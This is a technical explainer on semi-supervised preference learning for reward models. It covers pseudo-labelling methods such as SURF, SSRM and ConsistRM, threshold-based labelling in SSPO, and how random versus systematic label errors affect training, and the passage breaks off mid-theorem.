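# Semi-supervised preference learning: pseudo-labels, comparisons built from assumptions, and self-training drift

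## Preference labels and two ways to add to them without a judge

Preference learning trains AI systems on comparisons. A person looks at two short clips of a robot, or two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. A model then learns from many such picks what people tend to prefer. Engineers use it for goals they can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. Collecting picks takes time and money, but material to compare is almost free, since a simulated robot can move all day and a language model can answer as many prompts as it gets. Semi-supervised preference learning tries to use this surplus by training on unjudged comparisons as well as those people have judged. Labels for the unjudged comparisons come either from the model itself or from a stated assumption about which item ought to be better.

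### What a judge compares

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, established the usual way to collect preference labels for robots. They showed contractors pairs of segments, which are short sequences of an agent's states and actions, as clips of one to two seconds. The contractors, who had read a sentence or two about the task, could pick a clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the pair was left out of the data. An average answer took three to five seconds, and a whole experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. That is little time for one simulated task, but each task needed several hundred to several thousand answers. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, a later method for simulated robots, still name the cost of labels as an obstacle to wider use.

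Preference labels for text work the same way, with answers in place of clips. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a human labeller marks the one they prefer. Each example in the data then consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

### From choices to scores

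Most methods turn these choices into scores. A reward model is a neural network that gives each item a single number, r, and the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, converts two such numbers into a probability that a judge prefers A to B:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. For a robot segment, r is the sum of the rewards the network assigns to each step. Chess ratings use the same idea. Any model that outputs such a probability is a preference predictor, and a reward model becomes one when it is used to compare pairs.

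In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) list several alternatives to this rule. They say it is popular because its formula and the gradients needed for training have simple closed forms. The benchmark paper *B-Pref* (2021) uses the rule without assuming any knowledge of the teacher's irrationality or systematic bias, but warns that this can lead to poor inferences about what the teacher wants.

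To train the network, researchers minimise the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs. With y = 1 if the judge chose A, y = 0 if the judge chose B, and y = 0.5 for a tie, the loss on one pair is

L = −[y log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − y) log P(B ≻ A)]

If the network gave the chosen item a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it gave that item 0.1, the loss is 2.3, and the next training step moves the two scores much further. The formula doesn't depend on who supplied y, so a label has the same effect on the scores whether it came from a careful contractor or a programmer made it up.

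Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a language model's own probabilities can play the part of the score. The implicit reward of an answer y to a prompt x is

r̂(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference copy, usually the model from which training began, and β sets how strongly training ties the one to the other. An answer scores high if training has made it more likely than it used to be. (The full derivation has one more term, which depends on the prompt alone and cancels when two answers to that prompt meet.) Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made answer A twenty times likelier than before and answer B half as likely. The gap in implicit reward is then about 0.37, and the Bradley–Terry rule gives A a 59% chance of winning. So a language model trained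 with DPO is also a preference predictor, and it can label new pairs without anyone's help.

### Labels that no judge gave

Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish two ways of labelling unjudged material, one using model predictions and the other using assumptions. A prediction used as a label is called a pseudo-label. In SURF, the program draws a pair of segments from the unlabelled pool and uses the current predictor to predict which one the teacher would prefer. If the predictor's confidence clears a threshold, the program trains on that prediction as if it were the teacher's choice. The pool is practically endless because the program can keep drawing new pairs from a buffer of all the agent's past movements. The survey also lists methods that train generative networks to mimic human preferences under model predictions.

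An assumption-based comparison gets its label from a rule about where the two items came from, for instance that human-written text is better than model-written text. The rule may be wrong for a particular pair even if it holds for most, and because no person or model reads the two texts, the procedure has no step that would detect the error.

These labels fail for different reasons. A pseudo-label repeats the predictor's current output, so it adds no new information about the judge's preferences. If it helps, it must do so by extending existing judgements to new material. A comparison built from an assumption does add outside information, but that information may be false.

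Labels from a separate AI judge are different because a language model reads both answers, often with a written rubric, and chooses one. The items have therefore been judged, though not by a person. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tried both AI-judge labels and assumption-based comparisons on the same set of responses. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers, and in another, a rule set the preferences based on the size of the model that wrote each answer. When the AI judge is the model being trained, the labels are its own predictions, as with pseudo-labels.

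Data augmentation also makes new pairs, but out of old judgements. Park and colleagues cropped both clips of a judged pair to a shorter common length and kept the human label, on the reasoning that a teacher who prefers one clip will probably prefer a slightly trimmed version of it. That is an assumption as well, if a mild one. Kaufmann and colleagues nevertheless treat augmentation under its own heading, and the distinction is useful: behind each cropped pair stands a judge who saw the original. (Semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a term from 2016, is a neighbour in name only. It refers to agents that receive feedback on just some of their experiences.)

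### Random and systematic error

All of these labels contain mistakes, as do human labels. The harm depends less on how many labels are wrong than on which ones.

Suppose every label has the same chance e of coming out reversed, whatever the pair. This is random error. If a judge truly prefers A with probability P, a label for A can arise in two ways: the judge prefers A and the label stays as it is, with probability (1 − e)P, or the judge prefers B and the label flips, with probability e(1 − P). Together they make

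e + (1 − 2e)P

At e = 0.2, a true preference probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74, 0.6 becomes 0.56, and 0.5 stays the same. The preferences look weaker, but for any e below 0.5, probabilities above 0.5 stay above it, so the order is preserved. At e = 0.5 every probability becomes 0.5, and beyond that the order reverses. Christiano and colleagues built a version of this into their predictor. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters occasionally make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This amounts to e = 0.05, since half of all random answers are right by chance.

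Random label errors do harm even when they leave the preference order intact. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) proved an error bound for a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate e. The bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e) and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. At e = 0.2 the factor is 1.67, so keeping the same bound takes about 2.8 times as many labels. Ordinary DPO, which makes no correction, performs worse as more labels are flipped if the amount of data stays fixed. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a small language model on about 20,000 comparisons and reversed some of them at random. With a tenth of the labels flipped, the model won 45.9% of the time against the same model trained on the unaltered labels, where 50% would be a draw. It won 41.7% of the time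 with a fifth flipped and 34.5% with three tenths.

Systematic error depends on a recognisable feature of the items, so a model can learn it. The flip formula still holds for each pair, but e now varies between pairs, and a preference keeps its direction only where e is below one half. Suppose the shorter answer is better in 30% of pairs, and exactly those labels are flipped. If the same 30% error rate came from random flips, every preference would still point the right way. But in the flipped pairs a true preference of 0.9 for the shorter answer becomes 0.1, and the longer answer is now labelled the winner in every pair. A model can fit these labels perfectly with the rule "longer wins", and collecting more of them only reinforces that rule.

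Luo and colleagues measured this in simulations where a preference is a direction in a space of features. With correct labels, training with DPO's loss recovered a direction at an angle of about 0.15 from the true one. Randomly flipping 10% to 40% of the labels raised the angle to 0.38 on average, and flipping labels at the same rates according to a feature unrelated to the real preference raised it to 0.59. They also describe a case where a patterned minority of flips pulls the model towards a wrong direction, and their repair method, started from there, stays near it. This happens because the method treats labels as suspect only when they conflict with the fitted model's predictions, and by then those predictions match the wrong labels.

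Systematic label errors can do more or less harm than uniform ones, depending on which pairs they affect. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, flipped 10% to 40% of the labels in simulated walking and running tasks, sometimes uniformly and sometimes according to a feature of the segments. They trained the agents with a method designed to filter out uniform errors. On one walking task with 40% of labels flipped, the agent's average return was about 120 with uniform flips and 360 when the flips were concentrated on similar-looking segments. On a running task at the same rate, it was 309 with uniform flips and 2 with flips on the pairs where the reward model was least certain. These are averages over five runs with wide spreads, but the pattern makes sense, because confusing two nearly identical clips teaches a model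 little that is false. The same group used a small vision-language model as the judge for a pole-balancing task. It mislabelled 46% of the pairs, mostly ones with similar images, and the agent still learned, while the same share of uniform flips ruined its training. Under systematic errors, SURF often did worst of the four methods compared on the running task, and Li and colleagues suspect that its pseudo-labels amplified those errors.

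The harmful sort of pattern is common in text. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are chosen disproportionately often in preference datasets, and that training on such data greatly amplifies a slight skew. The error can also reverse direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers to school mathematics problems, while state-of-the-art models can overcorrect and penalise them.

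Length is only one such feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as jargon, vagueness or flattery, and compared models' preferences with the majority vote of three people. The two conflicted in 39.4% of tests. AI judges preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, and people about half the time. In a sample of the reward models' training data, annotators had picked the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one answer had it. Yet on the rewritten pairs, the reward models disagreed with people about jargon more than half the time. This is what one would expect from a learnable error, though it does not prove that the annotators' slight preference for jargon caused the large disagreement.

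### How researchers measure success

Work on simulated robots mostly evaluates methods by true return, the total reward the trained agent earns under a reward function that the learner never sees. A scripted teacher, a short program, uses the same hidden reward to compare segments. Park and colleagues chose this setup because it is fast and exact, while granting that human teachers would be ideal. But this teacher makes no mistakes unless someone programs them in, so a method can do well with it and still work badly with people. The hidden reward may also poorly reflect what people would want from the robot.

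Reward models are commonly tested by their accuracy on held-out human choices, which is the share of pairs outside the training data where the model prefers the same response as the person. Random errors in the test labels limit this accuracy. If a fifth of the labels are flipped, a flawless model scores 80%. Systematic errors are worse because the test labels usually share them. In the example above, a model that had learned "longer wins" would score 100% on held-out pairs with the same flaw, while a model with the right preferences would score 70%. Even when the test is sound, an average can hide a bias. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models to counter the five features they studied, conflict with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but overall performance on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, stayed about the same. The overall score alone would not have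 revealed the original fault or the improvement. High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a good agent. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work in which a reward model trained alongside one policy worked poorly for training a new one.

Language models themselves are usually evaluated by win rate. Two models answer the same prompts, an AI judge picks the better answer each time, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. The figures from Luo and colleagues above are win rates with a reward model as the judge. Unlike held-out accuracy, a win rate tests what a model writes, but it includes the judge's systematic errors. For example, AI judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 corrects its win rates for length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels did badly on that benchmark, and its answers were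 about 200 characters longer than those of the model trained on the size rule. The paper's likely explanation is that GPT-4o's bias towards long answers had passed into the labels, and the benchmark's correction then removed the advantage of length.

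## Pairs labelled by the preference predictor itself

Park and colleagues based their method, SURF, on pseudo-labelling in image classification, where a classifier labels the pictures it is most confident about and then trains on them. SURF does the same with pairs of segments of robot behaviour. It modifies PEBBLE (2021), in which an agent first explores widely without any reward and then learns from a reward model that is repeatedly updated with a teacher's answers. SURF changes only how the reward model learns.

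### One training step in SURF

Each update of the reward model goes as follows.

1. The program draws a batch of pairs that the teacher has judged, and μ times as many pairs from the unlabelled pool. Park and colleagues set μ to 4.
2. For each unjudged pair, the segment that the reward model thinks likelier to win becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The program ignores the pair unless the predicted probability of that win exceeds the confidence threshold τ, which is 0.99 on most tasks and 0.999 on three of them.
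4. It crops every pair, judged or not, from 60 steps to a random length between 45 and 55. Both segments of a pair get the same length, because a longer segment would have more rewards to add up. Their starting points can differ.
5. It computes the loss on the cropped pairs and adjusts the model.

The objective adds the loss on the two kinds of pair:

L_SSL = E[ L(A, B, y) + λ · L(A′, B′, ŷ) · 1(P(ŷ) > τ) ]

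L is the usual cross-entropy loss, (A, B) is a judged pair with the teacher's label y, and (A′, B′) is an unjudged pair with pseudo-label ŷ. P(ŷ) is the probability the predictor gives to its own choice. The factor 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so an unjudged pair below the threshold adds nothing to the loss. The weight λ sets how much pseudo-labels count relative to the teacher's labels, and Park and colleagues left it at 1. The predictor recomputes the pseudo-labels at every step, so they can change as it trains.

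SURF trains three reward models and has the teacher judge the pairs on which they disagree most, but it draws the unjudged pairs at random. This leaves the predictor to label the easy comparisons, since the hard ones go to the teacher.

### Results with a scripted teacher

On Window Open, where a simulated robot arm opens a window, SURF needed 400 answers from the teacher to match an agent trained directly on the true reward. PEBBLE performed much worse with the same 400 answers, and the original PEBBLE paper reports 2,500 answers for a comparable result. SURF matched the true-reward agent on four of the six manipulation tasks that Park and colleagues tried. It also beat PEBBLE on three walking and running tasks, with limits of 100 or 1,000 answers. With camera images instead of exact positions as input, 200 answers were enough for one walking task.

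Pseudo-labels account for only part of SURF's improvement, since SURF also crops the pairs the teacher labelled. Park and colleagues tested the two techniques separately and together on a walking task with 100 answers from the teacher. Pseudo-labels alone improved PEBBLE considerably, cropping helped with or without them, and using both worked best. Tests on two manipulation tasks showed the same pattern.

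They used the same walking task to vary the settings:

- Thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 worked about equally well, and 0.95 did worse. Image classifiers often use 0.95, but they choose among many classes. With only two possible answers, Park and colleagues suggest, the best threshold may be higher.
- The ratio of unjudged to judged pairs made little difference between 1 and 4. Performance dropped slightly at 7, which they attribute to overfitting to the unlabelled pairs.
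- The weight λ mattered more than either of these, so the default of 1 may not be the best choice.
- SURF beat PEBBLE at 50, 100, 200 and 400 answers, with the largest gains at 50 and 100.

These are averages over five runs. The tests used an error-free teacher, which favours pseudo-labels because a predictor that starts from correct judgements has fewer errors to copy.

### Why a model can learn from its own label

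It seems odd that a model could learn anything from an answer it has just given. The explanation starts with how hard each label pushes on the scores. Let d be the score of A minus the score of B, so that the predictor gives A the probability p = σ(d). If the label says that A wins with probability q, the slope of the loss is

∂L/∂d = p − q

A pseudo-label for A sets the target probability q to 1, so training widens the score gap in A's favour with a gradient of size 1 − p, where p is the predictor's probability that A is preferred. This gradient is small because the predictor was already fairly sure of A. It is at most 1 − τ, since a pair receives this label only when p reaches the threshold τ.

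| Score gap | Probability | Largest push from a pseudo-label at or above this gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

A gap of 2 between the pair's total scores passes a confidence threshold of 0.8 but not one of 0.99. At 0.99, a pseudo-label pushes the model at most a fiftieth as hard as a teacher's label does on a pair the model scores as even. This threshold is less selective than it looks, because over 60 steps an average advantage of only 0.08 per step, on a scale from −1 to 1, produces the required gap of 4.6. Late in training, the model also fits the teacher's labels, so they push it less and the pseudo-labels count for relatively more. Repeating a confident answer on the same pair still teaches the model very little.

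Cropping changes this, because SURF takes the label from the full pair and applies it to the shorter one. Suppose the gap of 4.6 is spread evenly over 60 steps. Cropping the pair to 45 steps reduces the gap to about 3.4 and the probability to 0.97, which triples the push to 0.03. If A won mainly because B stumbled in its last few steps, and the crop removes those steps, the gap may almost vanish and the push can approach 0.5. The model then has to learn to prefer A from the steps that remain. This helps if B was already unsteady in those steps, but if nothing else was wrong with B, the label is false for the cropped pair.

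The rest of what the model learns from its own labels comes from generalisation. For example, a reward model may score segments by speed and posture when the teacher's answers so far show only that speed is good. Suppose the fast segments in the unlabelled pool also tend to be the upright ones. The model confidently labels the fast segments as winners, and training on each label raises the weight on every feature in which the winner exceeds the loser, including posture. The model then scores an upright walker above a hunched one at the same slow speed, though no teacher compared the two. This improves the model if the teacher cares about posture, but otherwise introduces a systematic error.

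Park and colleagues describe pseudo-labelling as a form of entropy minimisation. Entropy measures how unsure a prediction is. It is one bit at a probability of 0.5, about half a bit at 0.88 and 0.08 bits at 0.99. Training on pseudo-labels lowers it across the pool. This helps when behaviours fall into distinct groups, such as walking and falling, and the teacher's preference depends on the group. In that case, a predictor that is unsure about many pairs has probably drawn its dividing line through the middle of a group, and training it to be more confident moves the line into the gap between groups. But a model can also become more confident without learning anything, for example by multiplying all its scores by ten, which drives every probability towards 0 or 1 and leaves the ranking unchanged. SURF's bound on the reward per step limits this scaling.

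Pairs suit this kind of labelling because the Bradley–Terry rule directly gives each pair a probability. A single answer has only a score, so methods that pseudo-label single answers, such as *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) and, for individual users, *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), need a further rule to turn that score into a label.

### What a threshold is for

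He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, give a different reason for the threshold. They write that a model trained on all the pseudo-labels would perform the same as the initial one. They cite a 2006 textbook for this claim but don't test it.

The claim is exact for soft labels, which record the predictor's probability rather than only its choice. If the predictor gives A a probability of 0.7 and the label also says 0.7, then p − q is zero and the pair doesn't change the model. This holds for every pair in the pool, however many there are. If the model has already converged on the judged pairs, adding its own soft labels to the training data doesn't change it.

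The claim fails for the hard labels that He and colleagues use, which round 0.7 up to 1. With hard labels, each pair pushes the model by 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the labelled choice, so a pair at 0.7 pushes by 0.3 and a pair at 0.55 by 0.45. Without a threshold, the model would therefore change most in response to its least confident labels, which is a better argument for a threshold than the one He and colleagues give. Their claim is still partly true, because a new model that reproduced every hard label would make the same choices on the pool as the old one, including the same mistakes. It could still differ in its confidence and on other pairs.

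### Self-training a reward model for text

In SSRM, He and colleagues pseudo-label pairs of chatbot answers. Most of the predictors are language models that read a prompt and two answers and reply with "A" or "B". The model's probability for that letter is used as its confidence, so it doesn't score each answer separately. The researchers gathered about 700,000 comparisons from eight public datasets, kept the labels on a fraction of them for training, and hid the rest of the labels. In each round, the current model labels the pairs whose labels were hidden, and those with a confidence of at least 0.8 are added to the labelled pairs for the next round of training.

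SSRM does not use cropping, but it starts each round from the original language model, because He and colleagues feared that training one model for several rounds would cause overfitting. The old model may be 95% sure of a pair, but the new one has not yet learned any preferences and may put it near 50%, so the label causes a large update. The new model thus learns from the pseudo-labels what the old one had learned, plus whatever it can generalise from many more examples.

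The experiments measured the accuracy of three models on the four categories of RewardBench. Llama3-8B started with a sixteenth of the labels and Gemma-2B with a quarter. PairRM, a much smaller model built for comparing answers, received no further labels and used a separate pool of 990,000 pairs.

| Model and training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, untrained | 44.69 | 53.29 | 59.15 | 50.82 | 51.99 |
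| 1/16 of labels | 96.09 | 40.79 | 62.37 | 76.11 | 68.83 |
| 1/16 of labels, then three rounds | 98.32 | 59.21 | 85.68 | 93.57 | 84.19 |
| 1/4 of labels | 98.04 | 59.21 | 84.37 | 93.26 | 83.72 |
| All labels | 98.60 | 65.35 | 88.81 | 92.07 | 86.21 |
| Gemma-2B, untrained | 52.51 | 50.00 | 42.36 | 48.50 | 48.34 |
| 1/4 of labels | 90.78 | 35.96 | 31.38 | 51.61 | 52.44 |
| 1/4 of labels, then three rounds | 94.41 | 35.65 | 53.79 | 66.33 | 62.54 |
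| All labels | 94.97 | 37.50 | 61.76 | 68.81 | 65.76 |
| PairRM, as released | 90.22 | 53.29 | 39.80 | 48.80 | 58.03 |
| Three rounds, no new labels | 91.51 | 42.98 | 88.91 | 57.09 | 70.12 |

Starting from 43,750 labels, a sixteenth of the full set, self-training raised Llama3-8B's average by 15 points, to within about two points of the model trained on every label. Training on 175,000 labels without self-training gives a similar average, 83.72, so self-training reduced the number of labels needed about fourfold, not sixteenfold. Two thirds of the gain came in the first round, when only about 8% of the hidden pairs passed the threshold. In the third round nearly half of them passed, but the average rose by only 1.4 points.

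The averages don't show the losses in Chat Hard, the category of difficult conversational pairs. Gemma-2B's score there fell from 50.00 to 35.96 during supervised training on real labels, and was 35.65 after three rounds of self-training. Random guessing would score 50, so the model had learned to prefer the wrong answer in most of these pairs. Llama3-8B's score also fell during supervised training, but self-training raised it above its starting level. PairRM began at 53.29 and lost ten points during self-training, while its Safety score more than doubled.

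He and colleagues attribute the falls to answer length. According to earlier work they cite, the better answers in Chat tend to be longer and those in Chat Hard simpler, so a model that improves on one may get worse on the other. A large model can learn both patterns, but a small one has to trade them off. This explanation fits Gemma-2B, which scored only 37.50 in Chat Hard even with all the true labels, so its pseudo-labels are very unlikely to be the cause. It fits PairRM less well, because PairRM lost ten points in Chat Hard and gained only one in Chat. No PairRM was trained on true labels for the same pool, so it is impossible to tell whether the pseudo-labels or the pairs themselves caused the fall.

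A threshold only works if confidence tracks accuracy. He et al. checked this for Gemma-2B with a calibration curve, which compares how sure a model is with how often it is right. After supervised training, the model was underconfident in the middle of the range, where it was right more often than its probabilities implied. After three rounds, the curve was much closer to the ideal, especially at high confidence. Over the same rounds, the probability it gave to the correct answer rose from mostly near 0.5. Entropy minimisation predicts this rise in confidence, and the calibration curve suggests that the model's accuracy justified it. But a curve over all pairs can look good even when the model does badly on one kind of pair, and the same Gemma-2B was wrong on nearly two thirds of Chat Hard.

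The self-trained predictor's labels also produced a better chatbot. He and colleagues labelled the same data with the Gemma-2B predictor before and after self-training, then used DPO to train a separate copy of a raw language model on each set of labels. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, the raw model scored 1.41. It scored 1.76 when trained on labels from the predictor before self-training and 2.29 when trained on labels from the predictor afterwards. All three scores are very low, so the experiment shows that the labels improved but shows little about how they would affect a capable chatbot.

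### Robots with ten labels

More recent work has tested how few judgements pseudo-labelling needs. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied SURF to ten judged pairs and a fixed collection of recorded robot behaviour. They compared it with a reward model trained on the ten pairs alone.

SURF raised the average success rate on four manipulation tasks from 31% to 51%. On four walking and hopping datasets, it lowered the average score from 65.3 to 59.5 (100 is roughly expert performance). The losses came from a one-legged hopping robot, whose score fell from 36.5 to 9.3 on one dataset and from 89.1 to 65.5 on another. SURF doubled the score on one dataset of a two-legged walker. Luu and colleagues think the losses were caused by inaccurate pseudo-labels from the reward model and by confirmation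 bias, the tendency of self-training to reinforce its own mistakes.

When Luu and colleagues labelled the unjudged pairs with the true reward, the walking and hopping average rose to 92.4, so the pairs themselves didn't cause the poor results. The two studies of SURF may also have had different results because they collected feedback differently. In the original experiments, the teacher kept answering questions as the agent learned, on pairs the reward models disagreed about, so new answers could correct old mistakes. In Luu and colleagues' experiments, the reward model got only the initial ten judgements. The dataset with the worst collapse was also the only one where people provided the ten labels, because scripted labels had not worked there for any method.

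Luu and colleagues' own method, VOTP, doesn't ask the reward model for labels. It compares unjudged clips with judged ones using a video model that other researchers had trained on recordings of everyday human activity. An optimal transport calculation then finds the cheapest way to match the two sets of clips, where the cost of a match is the difference between the clips as the video model represents them. Write μ_ia for the strength of the match between judged clip i and unjudged clip a. Let R_ij be 1 if the teacher preferred j to i, −1 if the teacher preferred i to j, and 0 if there was no preference. The score for an unjudged pair (a, b) is

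S(a, b) = Σ_i Σ_j R_ij (μ_ia μ_jb − μ_ib μ_ja)

If a looks like a clip that lost and b looks like the clip that beat it, S is positive and b is labelled as preferred. With these labels, the manipulation average reached 67.6% and the walking and hopping average 92.8, level with the true labels for the same pool. Tests on a real robot arm used five human judgements for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. Successes out of ten attempts rose from 5 to 8 for the banana and from 5 to 7 for the drawer.

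VOTP succeeds where SURF fails because its labels add information that the reward model lacks about which movements look alike. VOTP therefore also depends on the video model, whose biases can pass into the reward, as Luu and colleagues acknowledge.

Performance generally improved as Luu and colleagues raised VOTP's threshold, but on one hopping dataset it dipped at the highest values because few pairs in the fixed-size pool passed. SURF can avoid this shortage by drawing more pairs. Other methods for recorded data, such as *LEASE* (2024), combine the threshold with an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty.

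### Reward models that explain their choices

Recent reward models for text often write an assessment of both answers before they choose. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) self-trained such a model on a much larger scale than SSRM. It started with a million labelled comparisons, then ran three rounds on pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In each round the model labelled 750,000 pairs by majority vote over several attempts and trained on the 500,000 most confident labels. Keeping 300,000 or 700,000 gave worse results, which again shows a trade-off between too few labels and too many bad ones.

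Pseudo-labels by themselves added little. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models notice small differences in content, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 79.2% when trained only on the labelled data and 80.4% when also trained on bare pseudo-labels. This gain is much smaller than SSRM's. One likely reason is that a model trained on a million real labels has less left to learn. He and colleagues had seen a similar limit with Llama3-8B, which they started on a sixteenth of the labels because a quarter left so little room for improvement.

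The score rose to 85.7% when a second model wrote a justification for every label. This model had been trained on about 40,000 comparisons with explanations written by people, so it supplied information that the reward model's own choices lacked. When the reward model wrote the justifications itself, the score was 84.1%. The full system also had a final round of training on the human explanations, which the model that scored 79.2% did not, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the unlabelled pairs.

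Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, use a record of past labels in place of a confidence threshold. Their model judges each pair eight times, and every verdict counts as +1 or −1. The pseudo-label is the sign of a sum:

ŷ = sign(average of current verdicts + average of past pseudo-labels)

If the current verdicts split five to three against an answer, they average −0.25. If past labels for the pair average +0.5, the sum is still positive, so the label doesn't flip. The model then trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each verdict that matches the label and −1 for each that doesn't. Matching verdicts also get a small bonus if their written critique resembles the other critiques.

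Liang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and averaged five benchmarks:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9 |
| Majority vote on current verdicts only | 71.7 |
| Current verdicts and past labels | 72.2 |
| True labels | 72.5 |
| Current verdicts and past labels, with critique bonus | 73.5 |
| Current verdicts only, with critique bonus | 70.4 |

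The full method beat training on true labels by one point, but the true-label run had no critique bonus. Without the bonus, self-training scored 0.3 points below training on true labels. The record of past labels mattered most. Without it, the model with the bonus ended up slightly worse than before training. With it, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels rose from 80% to 91.5% during training.

The majority-vote run also tests He and colleagues' claim about unfiltered pseudo-labels in practice, because it used no confidence threshold. The model did change. Its score on RewardBench rose from 81.6 to 85.3, but its score on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, fell from 78.8 to 74.2. The average hides this substantial loss, as it did with SSRM.

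Wrong pseudo-labels did surprisingly little harm in the full method. When Liang and colleagues removed every pseudo-label that contradicted the true label and retrained, the average went from 73.5 to 73.3. Removing them made little difference because only about a tenth of the labels were wrong by late in training.

The ConsistRM paper describes its method as needing no human labels, but it used some to choose the training pairs. Filtering before training removed every pair on which the model had matched the true label in all eight attempts. Someone without labels could remove the pairs on which all eight verdicts agreed, but that would also remove those on which all eight were wrong.

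## Labelling single responses by a score threshold

The methods so far label pairs of responses, but most spare text has no second response to compare. Datasets for supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to imitate good answers, usually hold one response per prompt. Lee, Lim and colleagues developed SSPO to use such text for preference learning (*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, ICLR 2026). SSPO labels a response as winning if its score clears a threshold and as losing if it doesn't.

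### How SSPO sets the threshold

The score comes from the language model in training:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y | x)

Here |y| is the number of tokens (word pieces) in the response, so the score is the average log-probability per token times β, which Lee and colleagues set to 10. A response scores −6.9 if its tokens typically have a probability of 0.5, and −5.1 if they typically have a probability of 0.6. Unlike DPO's implicit reward, which measures how much more likely a response has become since training began, this score uses only the response's current likelihood, so it needs no reference copy of the model. *SimPO* (2024) introduced the score and showed that without dividing by length, one model's length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% and its answers became long and repetitive.

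On labelled pairs, SSPO trains with the Bradley–Terry loss, modified so that the winner must beat the loser by a margin. A single response with score r is compared with a hypothetical opponent whose score is exactly the threshold δ. The response then wins with probability σ(r − δ), so only δ remains to be chosen.

SSPO takes the answer from the labelled pairs. It scores both responses in each pair, then estimates how the winners' scores and the losers' scores are distributed by placing a small bell curve on every score and averaging the curves. The threshold is the value of δ with the smallest expected error:

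error(δ) = P(win) · (share of winners below δ) + P(lose) · (share of losers above δ)

Suppose the winners' scores are normally distributed around 1 and the losers' around −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If wins and losses are equally common, the best threshold is 0, and it mislabels 16% of responses. If 90% of responses are winners, the best threshold drops to −1.1, because a threshold of 0 would mislabel more winners than losers.

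The prior P(win) is the assumed share of unpaired responses that would beat their imagined opponents. It also weights the loss, so a prior of 0.9 makes winning labels count nine times as much as losing ones. No one knows the true share, so Lee and colleagues use 0.5. When they varied the prior on a Mistral model with 10% of the labels, the length-controlled win rate was 30.0% at 0.5 and about 25.6% at both 0.1 and 0.9.

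The scores shift as the model trains, so SSPO re-estimates the threshold on every batch and moves the old value a twentieth of the way towards the new one. It also changes how much each kind of data counts. The total loss is

L = γ · L_pairs + (1 − γ) · L_unpaired, with γ = max(γ_min, exp(−λt))

where t is the training step. At the start γ is close to 1, and the model learns almost entirely from real comparisons. With the decay rate used for Mistral, λ = 0.001, γ halves about every 700 steps. Its floor is the labelled pairs' share of the data, which is 2.9% for 611 pairs and 20,786 unpaired responses. The idea is to keep pseudo-labels out of the way until the scores can tell winners from losers. In practice the schedule made little difference: holding γ at 0.5 throughout gave 26.0% with 611 pairs, against 26.7% with the schedule.

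SSPO labels every unjudged response and uses its threshold only to divide winners from losers, whereas SURF and SSRM discard unjudged pairs below a confidence threshold. Before the prior is applied, a winning label pushes the score r up with a force of σ(δ − r), where δ is the threshold. That force is 0.5 for a response at the threshold and 0.05 for one 3 points above it. The formula implies that, as with any hard label, the push is strongest where the prediction is least certain, although Lee and colleagues write that responses far above the threshold receive a strong signal.

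### What the theorem guarantees

Lee and colleagues support the method with a theorem about when a threshold can separate winners from losers perfectly. Let the losers' scores have mean μ_l and the winners' scores mean μ_w, and let both have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. For n labelled pairs, a threshold δ = μ_l + t₁ = μ_w − t₂ lies above every loser and below every winner with probability at least 1 − α, provided that

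n · [exp(−t₁² / 2σ_l²) + exp(−t₂² / 2σ_w²)] ≤ α

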